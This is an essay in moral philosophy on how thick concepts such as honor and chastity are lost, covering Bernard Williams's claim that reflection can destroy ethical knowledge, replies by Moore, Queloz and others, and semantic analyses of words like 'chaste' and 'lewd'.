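# How moral concepts such as honor and chastity are lost

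## Thick concepts and the ways of losing one

The moral concepts of honor and chastity once governed much of life in Europe and well beyond it, but few people in many of the same places live by them now. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman who ignored another gentleman's challenge to a duel lost his standing, and an unmarried woman who took a lover could lose hers. Their descendants know both words, but few would fight a duel for the sake of honor or refuse a lover for the sake of chastity. *Honor Lost Altogether* (2019), published in the Christian magazine Tabletalk, quotes the sociologist Peter Berger, who described both concepts as obsolete in modern secular cultures, where people see them at best as "ideological leftovers".

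Something happened to concepts such as honor and chastity, but it is less clear what. People may have discovered that these concepts were mistakes, much as chemists discovered that there was no phlogiston. They may have dropped the concepts without making any such discovery. Or they may have kept the words but changed what they mean by them. Telling these possibilities apart takes some vocabulary, most of it from moral philosophy.

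### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers call *wrong*, *good* and *ought* thin concepts because they evaluate with little description. Calling an action wrong condemns it but tells the listener almost nothing else about it. A thick concept both evaluates and describes. Calling an action selfish also tells the listener that the agent put herself ahead of others to a marked degree. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives kind, tactful, boorish and cruel as examples, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* adds murder. A speaker who says "murder" instead of "killing" is also judging the killer.

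The term "thick concept" comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams held that the application of such a concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding", meaning that when the concept applies, someone usually has a reason to act. The philosopher A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, illustrates both features with infidelity. An accusation of infidelity typically gives people reasons to act, but it is mistaken if the accused has not broken any relevant agreement, however strongly the accuser feels.

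Neither mark sharply separates thick concepts from thin ones. Moral realists, who believe in objective values, will say that the world guides the use of *wrong* too. T. M. Scanlon, following a point of Samuel Scheffler's, observes that ethical theories also use concepts such as well-being, consent and privacy, which have plenty of empirical content, so thick and thin concepts differ in this respect at most by degree. Honor and chastity are thick enough that this doubt doesn't matter much for them.

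Some thick concepts carry values that a person may not share. Many people reject the sexual morality that "chaste" and "lewd" normally convey, and an atheist may reject the values conveyed by "blasphemous". Such people regard the concept as objectionable, but whether it is objectionable depends on whether its values ought to be rejected. Berger's remark concerns only what people regard as obsolete.

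### Honor and chastity

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, following the anthropologist Frank Henderson Stewart, treats honor as a right to respect. A group's honor code determines who has that right and how they lose it. Some people have honor for what they are (an emperor, a father) and others for what they have done. Someone who breaks the code should feel shame, and the rest of the group first stops respecting him and then actively disrespects him. Honor is more than reputation, because a man of honor wants to deserve respect and would not be satisfied with respect he got by fraud.

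In eighteenth-century England, as Appiah describes it, the honor code required upper-class men, but not upper-class women, to answer a challenge from another gentleman. It forbade the lower orders to duel at all. If a social inferior challenged a gentleman, the gentleman was supposed to beat him with a horsewhip. The choice of weapon was a feudal relic. Knights and esquires had ridden into battle while everyone else walked, and the horse remained a symbol of their rank.

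People who lived under such a code could see that it was not the whole of morality. In *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville gave refusing a duel as an example of an act that people had considered both virtuous and dishonorable.

Chastity is restraint in sexual conduct, held to be a virtue. It does not always require abstinence, since in Christian teaching a husband and wife are chaste if they are faithful to each other. The demand fell hardest on women, often as part of their honor. Demetriou (2023), in *Honor*, describes societies in which a woman's honor depends on her fertility and her chastity, and retells Livy's story of the Roman noblewoman Lucretia. A prince threatened to kill her and make it look as if she had been sleeping with a slave, and she submitted to rape to escape that disgrace. Her family told her that her honor was intact. She agreed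 that she had not sinned but killed herself anyway, so that no unchaste woman could use her example as an excuse. Her reasoning is hard to follow for a reader who thinks that a person can lose a virtue only by doing wrong, and restating it in terms of "good" and "wrong" does not help much.

### Words, concepts, practices and institutions

The loss of a word, a concept, a practice or an institution is easily mistaken for the loss of one of the others. A word is part of a language. A concept is roughly what the word means, and a different word can often express it. A practice is something people regularly do, and an institution is a standing arrangement of laws, offices or ranks.

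Almost nobody now calls a man a poltroon, but people still despise cowards, so the concept has survived the loss of the word. At many weddings a father still gives his daughter away, though few guests believe that she was his to give. The practice has outlived the concept that once made sense of it. Medieval courts gave up the practice of trial by ordeal but kept the concept of guilt, and judges still asked whether the accused was guilty.

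Article 587 of the Italian criminal code of 1930 is an example of an institution that relied on the concept of honor. It set a sentence of three to seven years for anyone who killed a spouse, daughter or sister on discovering her in an illicit sexual relationship, in anger at the offense to his own honor or the family's. Italy repealed the article in August 1981. Appiah, who cites it, argues that honor remains powerful in social life even where no law mentions it. His example is the shame of a betrayed husband, which is hard to explain as a response to a broken promise alone.

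Neither the end of dueling nor the survival of the word "honor" shows by itself whether anyone lost the concept of honor.

### Engaged and disengaged use

A historian of the duel may know exactly what honor required of a gentleman who had been called a liar, and know it better than some gentlemen did, but she would not act on it herself. Her use of the concept is disengaged, because she understands and reports it without judging by it. The duelist's use was engaged, because he made his own judgments with the concept and let them guide what he did. The same difference separates a Jew who observes Shabbat from a neighbor who knows the rules but shops on Saturday.

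Because the understanding can survive in this way, Queloz (2024) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that losing a concept is not primarily a matter of having no users left. Here, a concept is lost when engaged use of it ends in a community, whether or not the word or the understanding survives. One community can lose a concept that another still uses. Honor and chastity, for example, are not lost among people who commit honor killings. Demetriou cites a United Nations report on these killings, in which relatives kill thousands of women a year to clear the family name of the women's unchastity, or of their having been raped.

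Someone who has mastered a concept can still refuse to use it. In 1895 a barrister pressed Oscar Wilde in court to say whether a story in an Oxford magazine was blasphemous. Wilde was willing to call it disgusting and badly written, but he answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. He could have applied the word correctly. Other people disengage from a concept only partly. A woman may have stopped counting chastity as a reason for or against anything and still feel a pang of guilt that her grandmother would have recognized.

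If the philosopher John McDowell is right, even disengaged use requires more than a dictionary can supply. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his argument, which uses "chaste", an outsider with no grasp of the values behind the word could not tell what insiders would call chaste in a new case. Williams agreed, and held that even an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept before she can follow it. He also argued that people who reflect on such a concept can lose the knowledge they had by means of it. Someone who had found a neutral description covering all and only the chaste acts would reject McDowell's premise, since the outsider could then work from the description. But if the premise holds, a community can lose even disengaged use, and its members might be able to recite a definition of chastity without knowing how to apply it to new cases.

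### Three verdicts and a vanished institution

When a community has lost a concept, or seems to have, refutation is the verdict that judgments made with the concept were false because they rested on something untrue. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning wood gave off phlogiston, a substance they thought was present in everything combustible. No such substance exists, so every statement that charcoal was rich in it was false, however careful the chemist.

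To say that a concept was eliminated is to say that people stopped using it, though some judgments made with it may have been true. For example, English drapers used to sell cloth by the ell, which was 45 inches. Nobody needs the ell now, but a draper who said a cloth was twenty ells long could be right.

In reference shift, a word stays in use but comes to refer to something else. The Old English ancestor of "deer" referred to beasts in general, while the modern word refers to one family of them. Foxes stopped counting as deer because the word's use changed, not because naturalists discovered something about foxes.

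An institution can also disappear and leave a sound concept with nothing to apply to, which fits none of these verdicts. Under feudal tenure in England, a villein held land from a lord and was not free to leave the manor, while a franklin held his land freely. Whether a particular man was a villein was a question of fact, and historians still settle such questions from manorial records. Philosophers call the set of things a term truly applies to its extension. The extension of "villein" emptied over time as villeins ceased to exist, whereas that of "phlogiston" was always empty. The ell differs from both, because any piece of cloth still has a length in ells, whether or not anyone works it out.

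Part of gentlemanly honor may have been lost in the same way as the concept of a villein, because a social rank disappeared. If only a gentleman by rank could suffer an affront that called for a duel, then nobody could suffer one once the rank was gone. That would leave open what happened to the rest of honor, which never depended on the rank.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a moral concept has been refuted, someone must identify a specific claim, show that judgments using the concept depended on it, and show that it is false. It is not enough that people who used the concept also held false beliefs. There were brave men in 1700, even though many people who admired courage then had beliefs about the blood that no physician would now accept.

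Present-day distaste for a concept is even weaker evidence that judgments made with it are false. Philippa Foot, one of the philosophers who started the modern debate about these concepts, compared a speaker who avoids such a concept to someone who will say "dried plum" but not "prune". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the thing is still a prune even if the speaker refuses to call it one. Philosophers disagree about whether a rejected value can itself be false and so make the judgments false. People's reasons for giving up a concept are also separate from whether it is true, and a community could drop a false concept out of boredom.

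To show that a concept was eliminated, we need evidence of how people stopped using it. The useful records are letters, sermons, court cases and surveys in which people stop giving the concept as a reason. They should stop under pressures that expose no error in the concept, such as ridicule, a new law or compliance becoming more burdensome. A historian who has learned the concept should also be able to sort cases as its old users did and find some of their judgments correct. Word counts can't settle whether a concept was eliminated, because they don't distinguish a preacher's use of "chastity" from a historian's.

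One can detect a reference shift by taking a case whose facts nobody disputes and asking whether earlier and later speakers would apply the word to it. Demetriou notes that in Victorian England a person's "character" was his reputation, whereas today it is his actual moral quality. A thief whom nobody suspected had a good character in the Victorian sense and has a bad one in today's, even if he himself is the same. This test can mislead, because people also change what they say about a thing when they change their minds about it. People who stopped classing whales as fish, for example, were still using "whale" for the same animals.

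This makes honor a hard case. *Honor and Shame*, an encyclopedia article, reports that in the earliest definitions a man's honor consisted of his land, possessions and family, and that it later became a quality of individuals. Appiah holds that codes of honor vary enormously but the right to respect is a human universal, which would make many such changes new rules for the same thing. Demetriou holds that "man of honor" has come to mean someone with an inner quality close to integrity, which sounds more like a different thing. We can't use a list of changed uses to decide between these readings without first saying what honor was.

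The disappearance of an institution is the easiest of the four explanations to check, since the end of a law or a rank is usually documented. If this explanation is right, engaged use of the concept should decline after the institution ends and because it ended, and people should still be ready to apply the concept wherever the institution survives or returns. If they are reluctant to apply it even there, the institution's disappearance cannot be the whole explanation.

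## Williams's argument that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams argued that people can know things by means of a thick concept, then reflect on the concept, find that they can no longer use it, and so lose what they knew. He called this conclusion "notably un-Socratic", since Socrates had taught that people come to know by examining their beliefs. Williams's argument would explain what happened to chastity, which the end of an institution can't explain, because people still marry, commit adultery and gossip about both. If Williams is right about chastity, the people of an English village in 1700 sometimes knew that a neighbor was chaste, and their descendants have lost that knowledge without discovering that it was false, which would make this a case of elimination rather than refutation.

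### Knowledge in an unreflective society

The argument starts from an invented society that Williams calls hypertraditional. Everyone in it uses the same thick concepts, and nobody asks whether these are good concepts to use. Williams knows that real traditional societies do some of this questioning, but he leaves it out so that he can first ask what people could know without it.

Suppose that the headman of this society judges that a boy is F, where F stands for one of the local concepts. To know this, he must believe it, it must be true, and he must not have got it right by accident. Borrowing a phrase from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, Williams says that the belief must "track the truth", meaning that the headman would have believed something else if the facts had been different. Someone who sees a die come up six knows that it did, roughly because she would have seen a four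 if it had come up four. The headman can pass this test, because he will withdraw his judgment if he learns that the boy never did what people said he did. So if any judgments of this kind are true, the people who make them are well placed to know it.

It is harder to show that any of them are true, because an observer who does not use F cannot say in her own voice that the boy is F. Williams argues that she can still call the headman's statement true, and he illustrates this with school slang. Suppose pupils call one of their buildings Weeds, and only members of the school may properly use the name. A visitor cannot say "Robertson is at Weeds" without passing herself off as a member, but she can report that Smith said it and add that Smith was right. She can't use the sentence herself because she doesn't belong to the school, and that has no bearing on where Robertson is.

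The observer might instead think that all judgments about F are false, just as she thinks the local claims about magic are. A man who says that a spell killed his cow may have followed every local rule for detecting spells, but his claim about the cause is still false because spells don't kill cows. Judgments about F might similarly be false if they imply that it is right to treat people in ways that are not right.

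For Williams, whether they imply this depends on how we understand the society's practice. On what he calls the objectivist model, its members are trying in their own way to find the truth about values, which is the same for everyone. Their judgments then have implications they have never considered, as a remark about the stars does, and are unlikely to survive once someone considers those implications. On the nonobjectivist model, the judgments belong to a way of living and imply no answers to questions that nobody there has asked. So the members have ethical knowledge only if they are not searching for universal ethical truth. Williams accepts this odd result and limits what they know. They may know that the boy is F, but not that F is a better concept than the ones their neighbors use.

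Then visitors arrive, or someone reads some history, and people begin to reflect on whether they should judge one another in these terms at all. Williams takes it as obvious that such questions tend to unseat traditional concepts. This would do no lasting harm if the questioners ended up knowing more than before, but he thinks that, at least as things are, they don't. To ask whether a whole way of life is good, they need very general concepts such as *right*, and he thinks the world does not guide the use of those concepts as it guides the use of *coward*.

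Williams compares explaining ethical concepts with explaining color perception. An explanation of how people come to see tomatoes as red also shows why their eyes are a reliable guide to the surfaces of things, and they go on calling tomatoes red. An explanation of why a society has its ethical concepts shows that those concepts help its members find their way around in it. Any society that holds together has concepts that do this, so the explanation doesn't settle whether a particular society's way of life is good. Williams sees no hope that people will come to agree on an answer because it is true. Reflection can therefore take away knowledge that people had through their ethical concepts without replacing it with knowledge of the same kind, though some concepts survive reflection.

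Europe in 1700 was not hypertraditional. Christians had argued for centuries, for example, about whether celibacy was better than marriage. Many also held that God demanded chastity, and a judgment that depends on what God demands looks more like the claim about the spell than like "Robertson is at Weeds". Williams's argument applies to chastity only if people could judge a woman chaste without committing themselves to the theology. That is plausible for a villager who judged her neighbors by their behavior, but less plausible for a bishop.

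### Why the argument needs thick concepts to have no factual twin

Williams's conclusion would be unremarkable if a thick concept were just a description with an attitude attached. Prescriptivists such as the English philosopher R. M. Hare think that it is. On their view, "coward" describes a person's attitude to danger and also expresses the speaker's disapproval. If we take away the disapproval, we should be left with a purely factual concept that applies to the same people. As Moore points out, people could then still know what they had known through the thick concept. A woman who had stopped valuing chastity could put everything her grandmother knew into neutral words.

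Williams agrees with McDowell, who doubted that anyone could apply a thick concept to new cases without grasping its values. If a prescriptivist defines a chaste woman neutrally as one who "had no sexual relations outside marriage", the definition excludes Lucretia, though her family considered her chaste. Adding "willingly" fixes that, but the definition still covers a wife who spends her evenings trying to attract other men and never touches one. Many moralists would have denied that she was chaste. The prescriptivist can add another clause for her, and others for later cases. He has to rely on his own sense of what chastity was for to choose these clauses, though he might eventually arrive at a description that someone without that sense could use.

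Williams says there is no reason to believe that a neutral equivalent "will necessarily be available" and that it is very plausible that some ethical concepts lack one. But reflection could have destroyed knowledge of who was chaste only if *chaste* lacks one, and it isn't the best candidate, because so much of what people wanted to know when they asked whether someone was chaste was plain fact. Villagers who knew that their unmarried neighbor Mary was chaste knew, among other things, that she had no lover, which is a kind of fact people can still know. If Williams is right, they also knew something more about her, and only that further knowledge has been lost.

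*Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge* (Pryor, 2009) defends Williams and tries to say what the extra knowledge is. Pryor thinks it is knowledge that certain facts give people reasons to act, though other considerations may outweigh those reasons. On his account, a group develops a thick concept to encourage or discourage some kind of conduct, and nobody can properly understand the concept without seeing why the group picked out that conduct.

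This gives the extra knowledge some content, but also makes it easier to deny that the villagers had it. Suppose they claimed to know that Mary's having no lover was a reason to respect her more than her sister. Someone who now thinks it was no reason at all must say they were mistaken. Or she could accept that it was a reason for them, given how they lived, but not for her. That is close to what Williams wants to say, but the villagers are unlikely to have limited their claim to themselves.

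### Three ways of leaving a concept behind

Williams applied his argument to chastity in 1995, in a reply to his critics that Moore quotes. He wrote that when reflection destroys ethical knowledge, it leads people "to give it up, lose hold on it, or simply drift away from it". He added that modern societies had done one or more of these things with the concept of chastity in the past two centuries or less, but he did not say which of these three different processes had occurred.

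A person gives up a concept by deciding to stop using it. For example, a student might decide never again to judge anyone by their chastity, and be able to explain that she did so because her college punishes women for sexual conduct it forgives in men.

People can lose a concept they would rather keep. For example, a father might believe that chastity matters and want his daughter to believe it too. When she asks why, he can only think of answers about disease or unwanted babies. He still uses the word, but he doesn't know what to say about a couple who have lived together faithfully for ten years without marrying.

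People can drift away from a moral concept without a decision or a struggle. Parents who grew up with the concept seldom mention it, their children pick up a few phrases, and their grandchildren are puzzled when they come across it in a novel.

These processes leave different evidence. People who give up a concept tend to leave arguments against it, while people who are losing hold of one defend it on grounds that keep changing. Drift leaves little except silence, but people are also silent about concepts they take for granted.

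Drift also fits Williams's thesis less well than the other two. The student reflected, and the father had to reflect once his daughter asked. But the parents who stopped mentioning chastity may just have been thinking about other things. If contraception or city life made the concept less useful before anyone questioned it, a society could have lost the knowledge without much reflection.

### Moore's partial defense

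Moore argued against Williams's thesis in 1991 but had accepted much of it by 2003. He first separates it from some harmless claims. A juggler who thinks about what his hands are doing may no longer know how to go on, and a flustered examinee who wonders why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is the right answer. Nothing in principle prevents the juggler from reflecting and juggling at once. By contrast, a man who knows how to avoid facing an unpleasant truth about himself cannot do so while reflecting on what he is doing, but his knowledge is only a knack. Williams claims that reflection can make people lose knowledge of what is the case, and that they cannot recover it while they go on reflecting.

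On Moore's account, this happens when people learn more about history or human nature and find that some of the beliefs that gave a concept its point are false. The concept itself is neither true nor false, but people discover that it doesn't do something they thought it did, and they no longer want to think in its terms. Suppose people prized chastity because they thought that taking a lover permanently coarsened a woman's mind. When they learn that it doesn't, they have less reason to classify women as chaste or unchaste, but they haven't learned that they misclassified any woman.

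In this way, a society could drop a concept because of an error and still have made true judgments with it. But if calling a woman unchaste already meant saying that her mind was coarsened, the judgments were false, and we should say they were refuted.

Moore offers two analogies to show that his account is coherent, one involving school slang and the other tense. Before 1969 people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it and what made it true, but the same judgment would be false if we made it now, because our position in time has changed. In the ethical case, people's ethical point of view has changed. Moore thinks tense is a better comparison than the slang, and refers to the philosopher Warren Quinn on that point. A visitor who can't use the slang name "Weeds" for a building can still call it something else and say that Robertson is in it, so she has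 lost no information.

Moore admits that the comparison with tense has limits. Anyone today can assert "No one has ever walked on the moon", although it would be false, whereas someone who has lost a thick concept can't use it even to say something false, unless she is playing a part. We might also think that we can still express the old knowledge by saying "Before 1969, no one had ever walked on the moon". Moore replies that what people knew in 1960 made no reference to 1969 and that some philosophers think the tense was part of what they knew. On Moore's view, we can establish that they were right, but we can't share their knowledge. This may be correct, but it makes the loss seem slight, since a historian of spaceflight doesn't seem to be missing anything.

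The other analogy is with geometry. Mathematicians can prove that the angles of a triangle in Euclidean space add up to two right angles. People believed for centuries that physical space was Euclidean, but it isn't. They might one day abandon Euclid's concepts for that reason, and the theorem would still be true. An objector will say that they could always take the concepts up again, if only for theoretical purposes. Moore agrees, and says the analogy fails here because nobody can use a thick concept for purely theoretical purposes. Using one brings practical commitments, which people can't take on without some confidence in the concept.

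The analogy has another weakness, which Moore does not mention. The theorem that remains true is about Euclidean space, but a surveyor who said in 1700 that the angles of a triangular field added up to exactly two right angles was talking about the physical world. He was probably wrong, though his instruments could not have shown it. Judgments of chastity were about actual women, so they resemble the surveyor's claim more than the theorem.

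It also remains unclear why people who have abandoned a concept can't recover it. In the case of tense, the passage of time is enough to explain this. For the ethical case, Moore imagines people who use a concept to draw a distinction they think matches a genetic one, and who then discover that no such genetic distinction exists. They could hardly go back to using the concept, because the distinction it draws would now look completely unprincipled to them. But Moore is more skeptical about this part of Williams's thesis, and he leaves open whether the impossibility is psychological, sociological or something stricter.

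It is easy to imagine a religious convert who gave up the concept of chastity at twenty and took it up again at forty, fully aware of everything that had turned her against it. She would be a counterexample to any strict version of Williams's argument. Williams would have to say that she had stopped reflecting at the relevant level, and she might reasonably resent that.

### Objections from Descartes and from the cognitivists

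Philosophers who have disagreed with Williams's thesis include Simon Blackburn, McDowell, Hilary Putnam and J. E. J. Altham. Moore finds the basis for one powerful objection in Williams's own 1978 book on Descartes, where Williams held that knowledge is of "what is there anyway". If two people each know something but nobody can combine their judgments, there must be some way to understand how both judgments can be knowledge of the same world.

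Suppose a duelist knows that a man who shot his friend at dawn behaved honorably, and a Quaker knows that the man behaved brutally. Anyone who wants to explain how both judgments can be knowledge must step back and reflect on them. Her explanation would fail if, while reflecting, she could not fully acknowledge what the duelist and the Quaker each know. So it seems that their knowledge must be able to survive reflection.

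Williams could reply that ethical knowledge is not knowledge in the strict sense used in his book on Descartes. Moore thinks this would damage Williams's position too much, because it would weaken either his claim that there is ethical knowledge or his argument in the Descartes book.

Moore's preferred reply is that one can acknowledge someone's knowledge without sharing it. He compares this to mentioning a word without using it, as when a speaker says that "cats" has four letters. A historian can learn enough about the duelist's world, and about what happened that morning, to see that he was right by his own concepts. She can mention the concept of honor in explaining this without using it to make a judgment of her own. In 1991 Moore assumed that nobody could explain how a judgment amounts to knowledge without being ready to endorse it. By 2003 he thought that an indirect endorsement was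 enough.

This reply works only if what the historian knows guarantees that the duelist was right. Moore says that it entails this in some "non-trivial" sense, which he doesn't spell out. If her facts settle that the man behaved honorably, it is unclear why she can't draw that conclusion herself. Disliking the word would not be enough to stop her, because then she would be in the same position as the visitor who can't say "Weeds".

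Cognitivists, who hold that ethical judgments can express knowledge, welcome Williams's premise about thick concepts but don't see why the knowledge should be so easy to lose. In *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, Thomas reports an exchange about some boys who set fire to a cat. The philosopher David Wiggins held that there was "nothing else to think" but that the act was cruel. Williams agreed that this was true for anyone who uses the concept *cruel*, but he said that nothing in the situation could lead a person to use it if she didn't already. This puzzles cognitivists, because they think someone who watches the cat burn and doesn't see cruelty has missed something that is there.

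Some cognitivists hold that all societies share a core of ethical concepts but express them differently. Chastity might then be a local version of something people still care about, such as being faithful to a partner, and some of what the villagers knew about Mary would survive in different terms. Williams replied that nobody had produced a theory of this core that also explained why people get it wrong, and that to pretend otherwise was "simply bluff".

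Thomas also suspects that Williams makes an unreasonable demand in his story of the hypertraditional society. Societies change piecemeal, and it is not clear why people who drop one concept should have to defend their whole outlook from outside it. He wonders whether Williams had taken too much from Alasdair MacIntyre, who believed that modern moral thought was in fragments. He concludes that Williams's case against the cognitivists is "not proven", a phrase taken from a verdict in Scottish courts.

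Piecemeal change also casts doubt on the premise that people get no equivalent knowledge in return. When Williams says that reflection supplies none, he is thinking of very thin concepts such as *right*. But people who no longer ask whether a woman is chaste can still ask whether she consented, or whether she deceived anyone, and the facts guide their answers at least as firmly as they guided judgments of chastity. They may have lost what the villagers knew, but they may also know similar things that the villagers never thought to ask about.

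### Judging past societies

Williams rejects the usual relativist arguments that if a duelist and his friends sometimes knew that a man had behaved honorably, nobody today is entitled to call their way of life wrong. The Greek thinker Protagoras said that when one person finds the wind cold and another finds it warm, it is simply cold for one and warm for the other. "Wrong" doesn't work this way, because people who have just met another society can't discover that they always meant "wrong for us". It also doesn't follow that every society should tolerate every other society's values, since that is itself a moral rule for all societies. People who don't practice human sacrifice may well understand the ritual differently from those who do, but they are right that it is the deliberate killing of a captive, and that is enough for them to be horrified.

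But Williams also thinks that if people know how much ethical outlooks vary, and why, it is inadequate for them to say only that they are right and everyone else is wrong. He called his own position the relativism of distance. As Moore summarizes it, the question of whether another society's outlook is right or wrong need arise only if that society is metaphorically close enough to one's own. Unlike a standard relativist, who tells people what to judge, for example that dueling was right for duelists, Williams tells them only that there are some judgments they need not make. He does not extend this to science, where a chemist who believed in phlogiston was wrong however long ago he lived.

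Queloz takes the relevant distance to be a lack of practical pressure. Nobody now has to decide how to live alongside the gentlemen who fought duels in 1780, so a historian who declines to condemn them isn't evading anything. A police officer who learns that a family is planning to kill a daughter for unchastity has to act at once, and whether the family is applying its own concepts correctly doesn't matter to the officer's decision. Time alone doesn't determine how distant an outlook is, since a town council may still have to decide whether to keep a statue of a famous duelist.

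The relativism of distance concerns whole outlooks, so it leaves open whether a particular gentleman behaved honorably on a particular morning.

### Confidence and what people gain by losing a concept

Williams held that confidence, not knowledge, sustains the thick concepts that survive reflection, but he said little about what confidence is. Queloz has since developed an account in which people who are confident in a concept treat the reasons it supplies as their own and have the feelings that go with it. Confidence in a concept differs from confidence in a judgment. A visitor to an aquarium may be unsure whether the animal in front of her is a cannonball jellyfish without doubting that "cannonball jellyfish" is a sensible category.

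According to Queloz, reflection undermines confidence in a concept when people know of alternatives and see no independent reason to prefer their own. He retells a story from Herodotus in which Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks how much money they would want to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to mention such a thing. Someone who hears both answers may start to wonder about her own reaction.

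But not every difference in concepts has this effect. Nobody is unsettled to learn that Charlemagne's court had no concept of online privacy, because the reason is obvious. It is less obvious why some people have no concept of chastity, and a defender can't supply a reason by warning that people without the concept would become unchaste, since that warning already relies on the concept.

On this account, people who have lost confidence in a concept can use it only in a disengaged way. They can see that Mary met the standard for chastity and that the villagers had good reason to say so, yet they don't count "Mary was chaste" among the things they know. This sounds paradoxical, because someone who sees that a judgment is true and well supported would normally count as knowing it. Pryor explains that people lose the knowledge when they lose the capacity to believe the judgments, since knowledge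 requires belief.

Williams regretted the loss of ethical concepts in general. In a passage that Thomas quotes, he says that we have too few ethical ideas and should cherish as many as we can. Queloz is less regretful. He describes a young man who casually uses a derogatory slang term. If the term tracks features that are easy to observe, the young man may apply it accurately and on good grounds, and Queloz is willing to call his judgments knowledge. As he grows up, he comes to object to classifying people this way and can no longer use the term. On Queloz's view, his earlier judgments remain as true as they were. He has lost some knowledge, but he now thinks it wasn't worth having, and the loss is an ethical gain.

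To say whether the loss of chastity was also a gain, we need a way to assess the concept. Williams thought people could at most reflect on a concept and find nothing that led them to abandon it. Queloz thinks they can sometimes know that a concept is the best one for particular people in particular circumstances. By that standard, chastity might have suited a village in 1700, when nobody there had reliable contraception and a child without a father was likely to go hungry, but it might not suit the same village today. Villagers in both periods could agree about which women had been chaste, though even in 1700 the women expected to be chaste might have questioned whether this suited them.

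## Whether judgments made with a rejected concept were ever true

Williams and Queloz both assume that the villagers of 1700 were sometimes right to call a neighbor chaste. This is awkward for people who reject the values behind the word. If they agree that the neighbor was chaste, they seem to be giving her praise they don't mean. If they deny that she or any other woman was chaste, they seem to be claiming that no woman in 1700 abstained from sex outside marriage. The concept of chastity was refuted only if they ought to deny that any of these women were chaste.

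### From "rude" to "lewd"

In 1958 Philippa Foot published an argument that makes the awkwardness worse. She wanted to show that moral disputes need not break down, with each side keeping its own attitude and no facts to settle the matter. Her example was rudeness, which she thought consists in causing offense by showing a lack of respect. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, sets out her reasoning. Suppose someone admits that a dinner guest caused offense in this way but denies that he was rude. Foot says that we would stare at him and ask what sort of behavior he does call rude, and he would have no answer. But "rude" also expresses disapproval, so the argument can go one step further:

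- The guest caused offense by showing a lack of respect.
- So the guest was rude.
- So the guest did something that was bad in a way.

The words "in a way" allow that he may have had an excellent reason to be rude.

If both steps follow from the meanings of the words, then a plain fact about a dinner party entails a value judgment. Someone might object that the first line isn't a plain fact. A touchy host can take offense at nothing, and if we add that the offense must be justified, the premise contains a value judgment. Eklund thinks we can avoid this problem by describing in detail some behavior that anybody would call rude, even if we can't say what all rude behavior has in common.

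A more serious problem appears when "lewd" replaces "rude":

- The dance was an overt display of sexuality.
- So the dance was lewd.
- So the dance was bad in a way.

A critic of the concept accepts the first line and rejects the last. Eklund admits that "overt display of sexuality" is a crude description of lewdness, but a better one would not help, because the critic doesn't think any sexual display is bad merely for being one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare replied to Foot along these lines in 1963, with ethnic slurs as his example. Someone can accept that a man is German without being committed to the contempt that a slur for Germans conveys.

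Foot allowed that people who dislike a concept can decline to use it. A man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people as polite or rude, and then refuse to discuss etiquette. But Eklund points out that if her inference is valid, the guest was still rude and still did something bad, and this man is only declining to state that truth. Oscar Wilde's refusal to use the word "blasphemous" similarly leaves open whether the story in the Oxford magazine was blasphemous.

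So the critic has to reject one of the steps. She can deny that the dance was lewd, but then she will presumably have to say that nothing ever was, in which case the concept has been refuted. Or she can agree that the dance and plenty of other things were lewd, but deny that this made them bad. In that case, people who stop using the concept have eliminated it without refuting it.

### One sentence and four analyses

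The choice depends on what a sentence such as "Pamela is chaste" means. Pamela, named after the heroine of Samuel Richardson's 1740 novel, is a maidservant. She has no lover, wants none, and has turned down her employer. She is also kind to her parents. D stands for the descriptive part of "chaste", taken here to be "sexually restrained". McDowell and Williams doubted that a neutral description would ever fit such a word exactly, but a rough one is enough to compare the analyses. Suppose also that the critic is right and restraint is not admirable in itself, however useful it may have been. If the critic is wrong, Pamela is chaste on all four analyses and there is no puzzle.

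The simplest analysis is "D and good". On this view, "Pamela is chaste" means that Pamela is sexually restrained and good in a way. She is restrained, and she is good to her parents, so the sentence is true and "Pamela is not chaste" is false. But her kindness to her parents should not affect whether she is chaste. As Eklund observes, the analysis also gives the critic nothing to object to, because it doesn't connect the goodness with the restraint.

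On the "good because D" analysis, Pamela is chaste only if her restraint makes her good in a way, and the critic denies that it does. The fact that restraint kept her healthy doesn't make her chaste either. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, points out that abstinence might be good as a way of avoiding venereal disease or of pleasing the priest, but we don't praise anyone for that by calling them chaste. So "Pamela is chaste" is false, as it would be of any other woman, and the extension of "chaste" was always empty, like that of "phlogiston". "Pamela is not chaste" is true, and so is the same denial about her sister, who has had three lovers. The villagers who said that the sister was not chaste were therefore right, though only because nobody was. But they were wrong if they called her unchaste, meaning that she was bad because she was unrestrained.

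The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a more elaborate analysis of "lewd" in 1992, which Eklund quotes and criticizes. Gibbard starts from L-censoriousness, his name for the outraged shock people feel when they find something lewd. On his analysis, to call an act lewd is to say that the agent warrants this feeling by going beyond certain limits on sexual display, and that going beyond those limits generally warrants it. We can adapt this to "chaste" by supposing that people feel a special esteem when they find someone chaste. "Pamela is chaste" then means that she warrants this esteem by keeping within certain limits on sexual conduct, and that keeping within them generally warrants it. If keeping within those limits never warrants such esteem, the sentence is false and its negation is true.

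Gibbard adds that nobody can use "lewd" properly without accepting that it is important to limit sexual display. The villagers would meet the matching condition for "chaste", but the critic would not. Eklund complains that Gibbard doesn't say what happens when she uses the word anyway. Her sentence might only be misleading, or it might be neither true nor false. Gibbard may not need to decide, because as a non-cognitivist he thinks moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. But a stricter condition would make the sentence true or false only if the limits really are important. If they aren't, "Pamela is chaste" would resemble "The king of France is bald", which many philosophers think is neither true nor false when France has no king. Its negation and everything else the villagers said about chastity would also lack a truth value.

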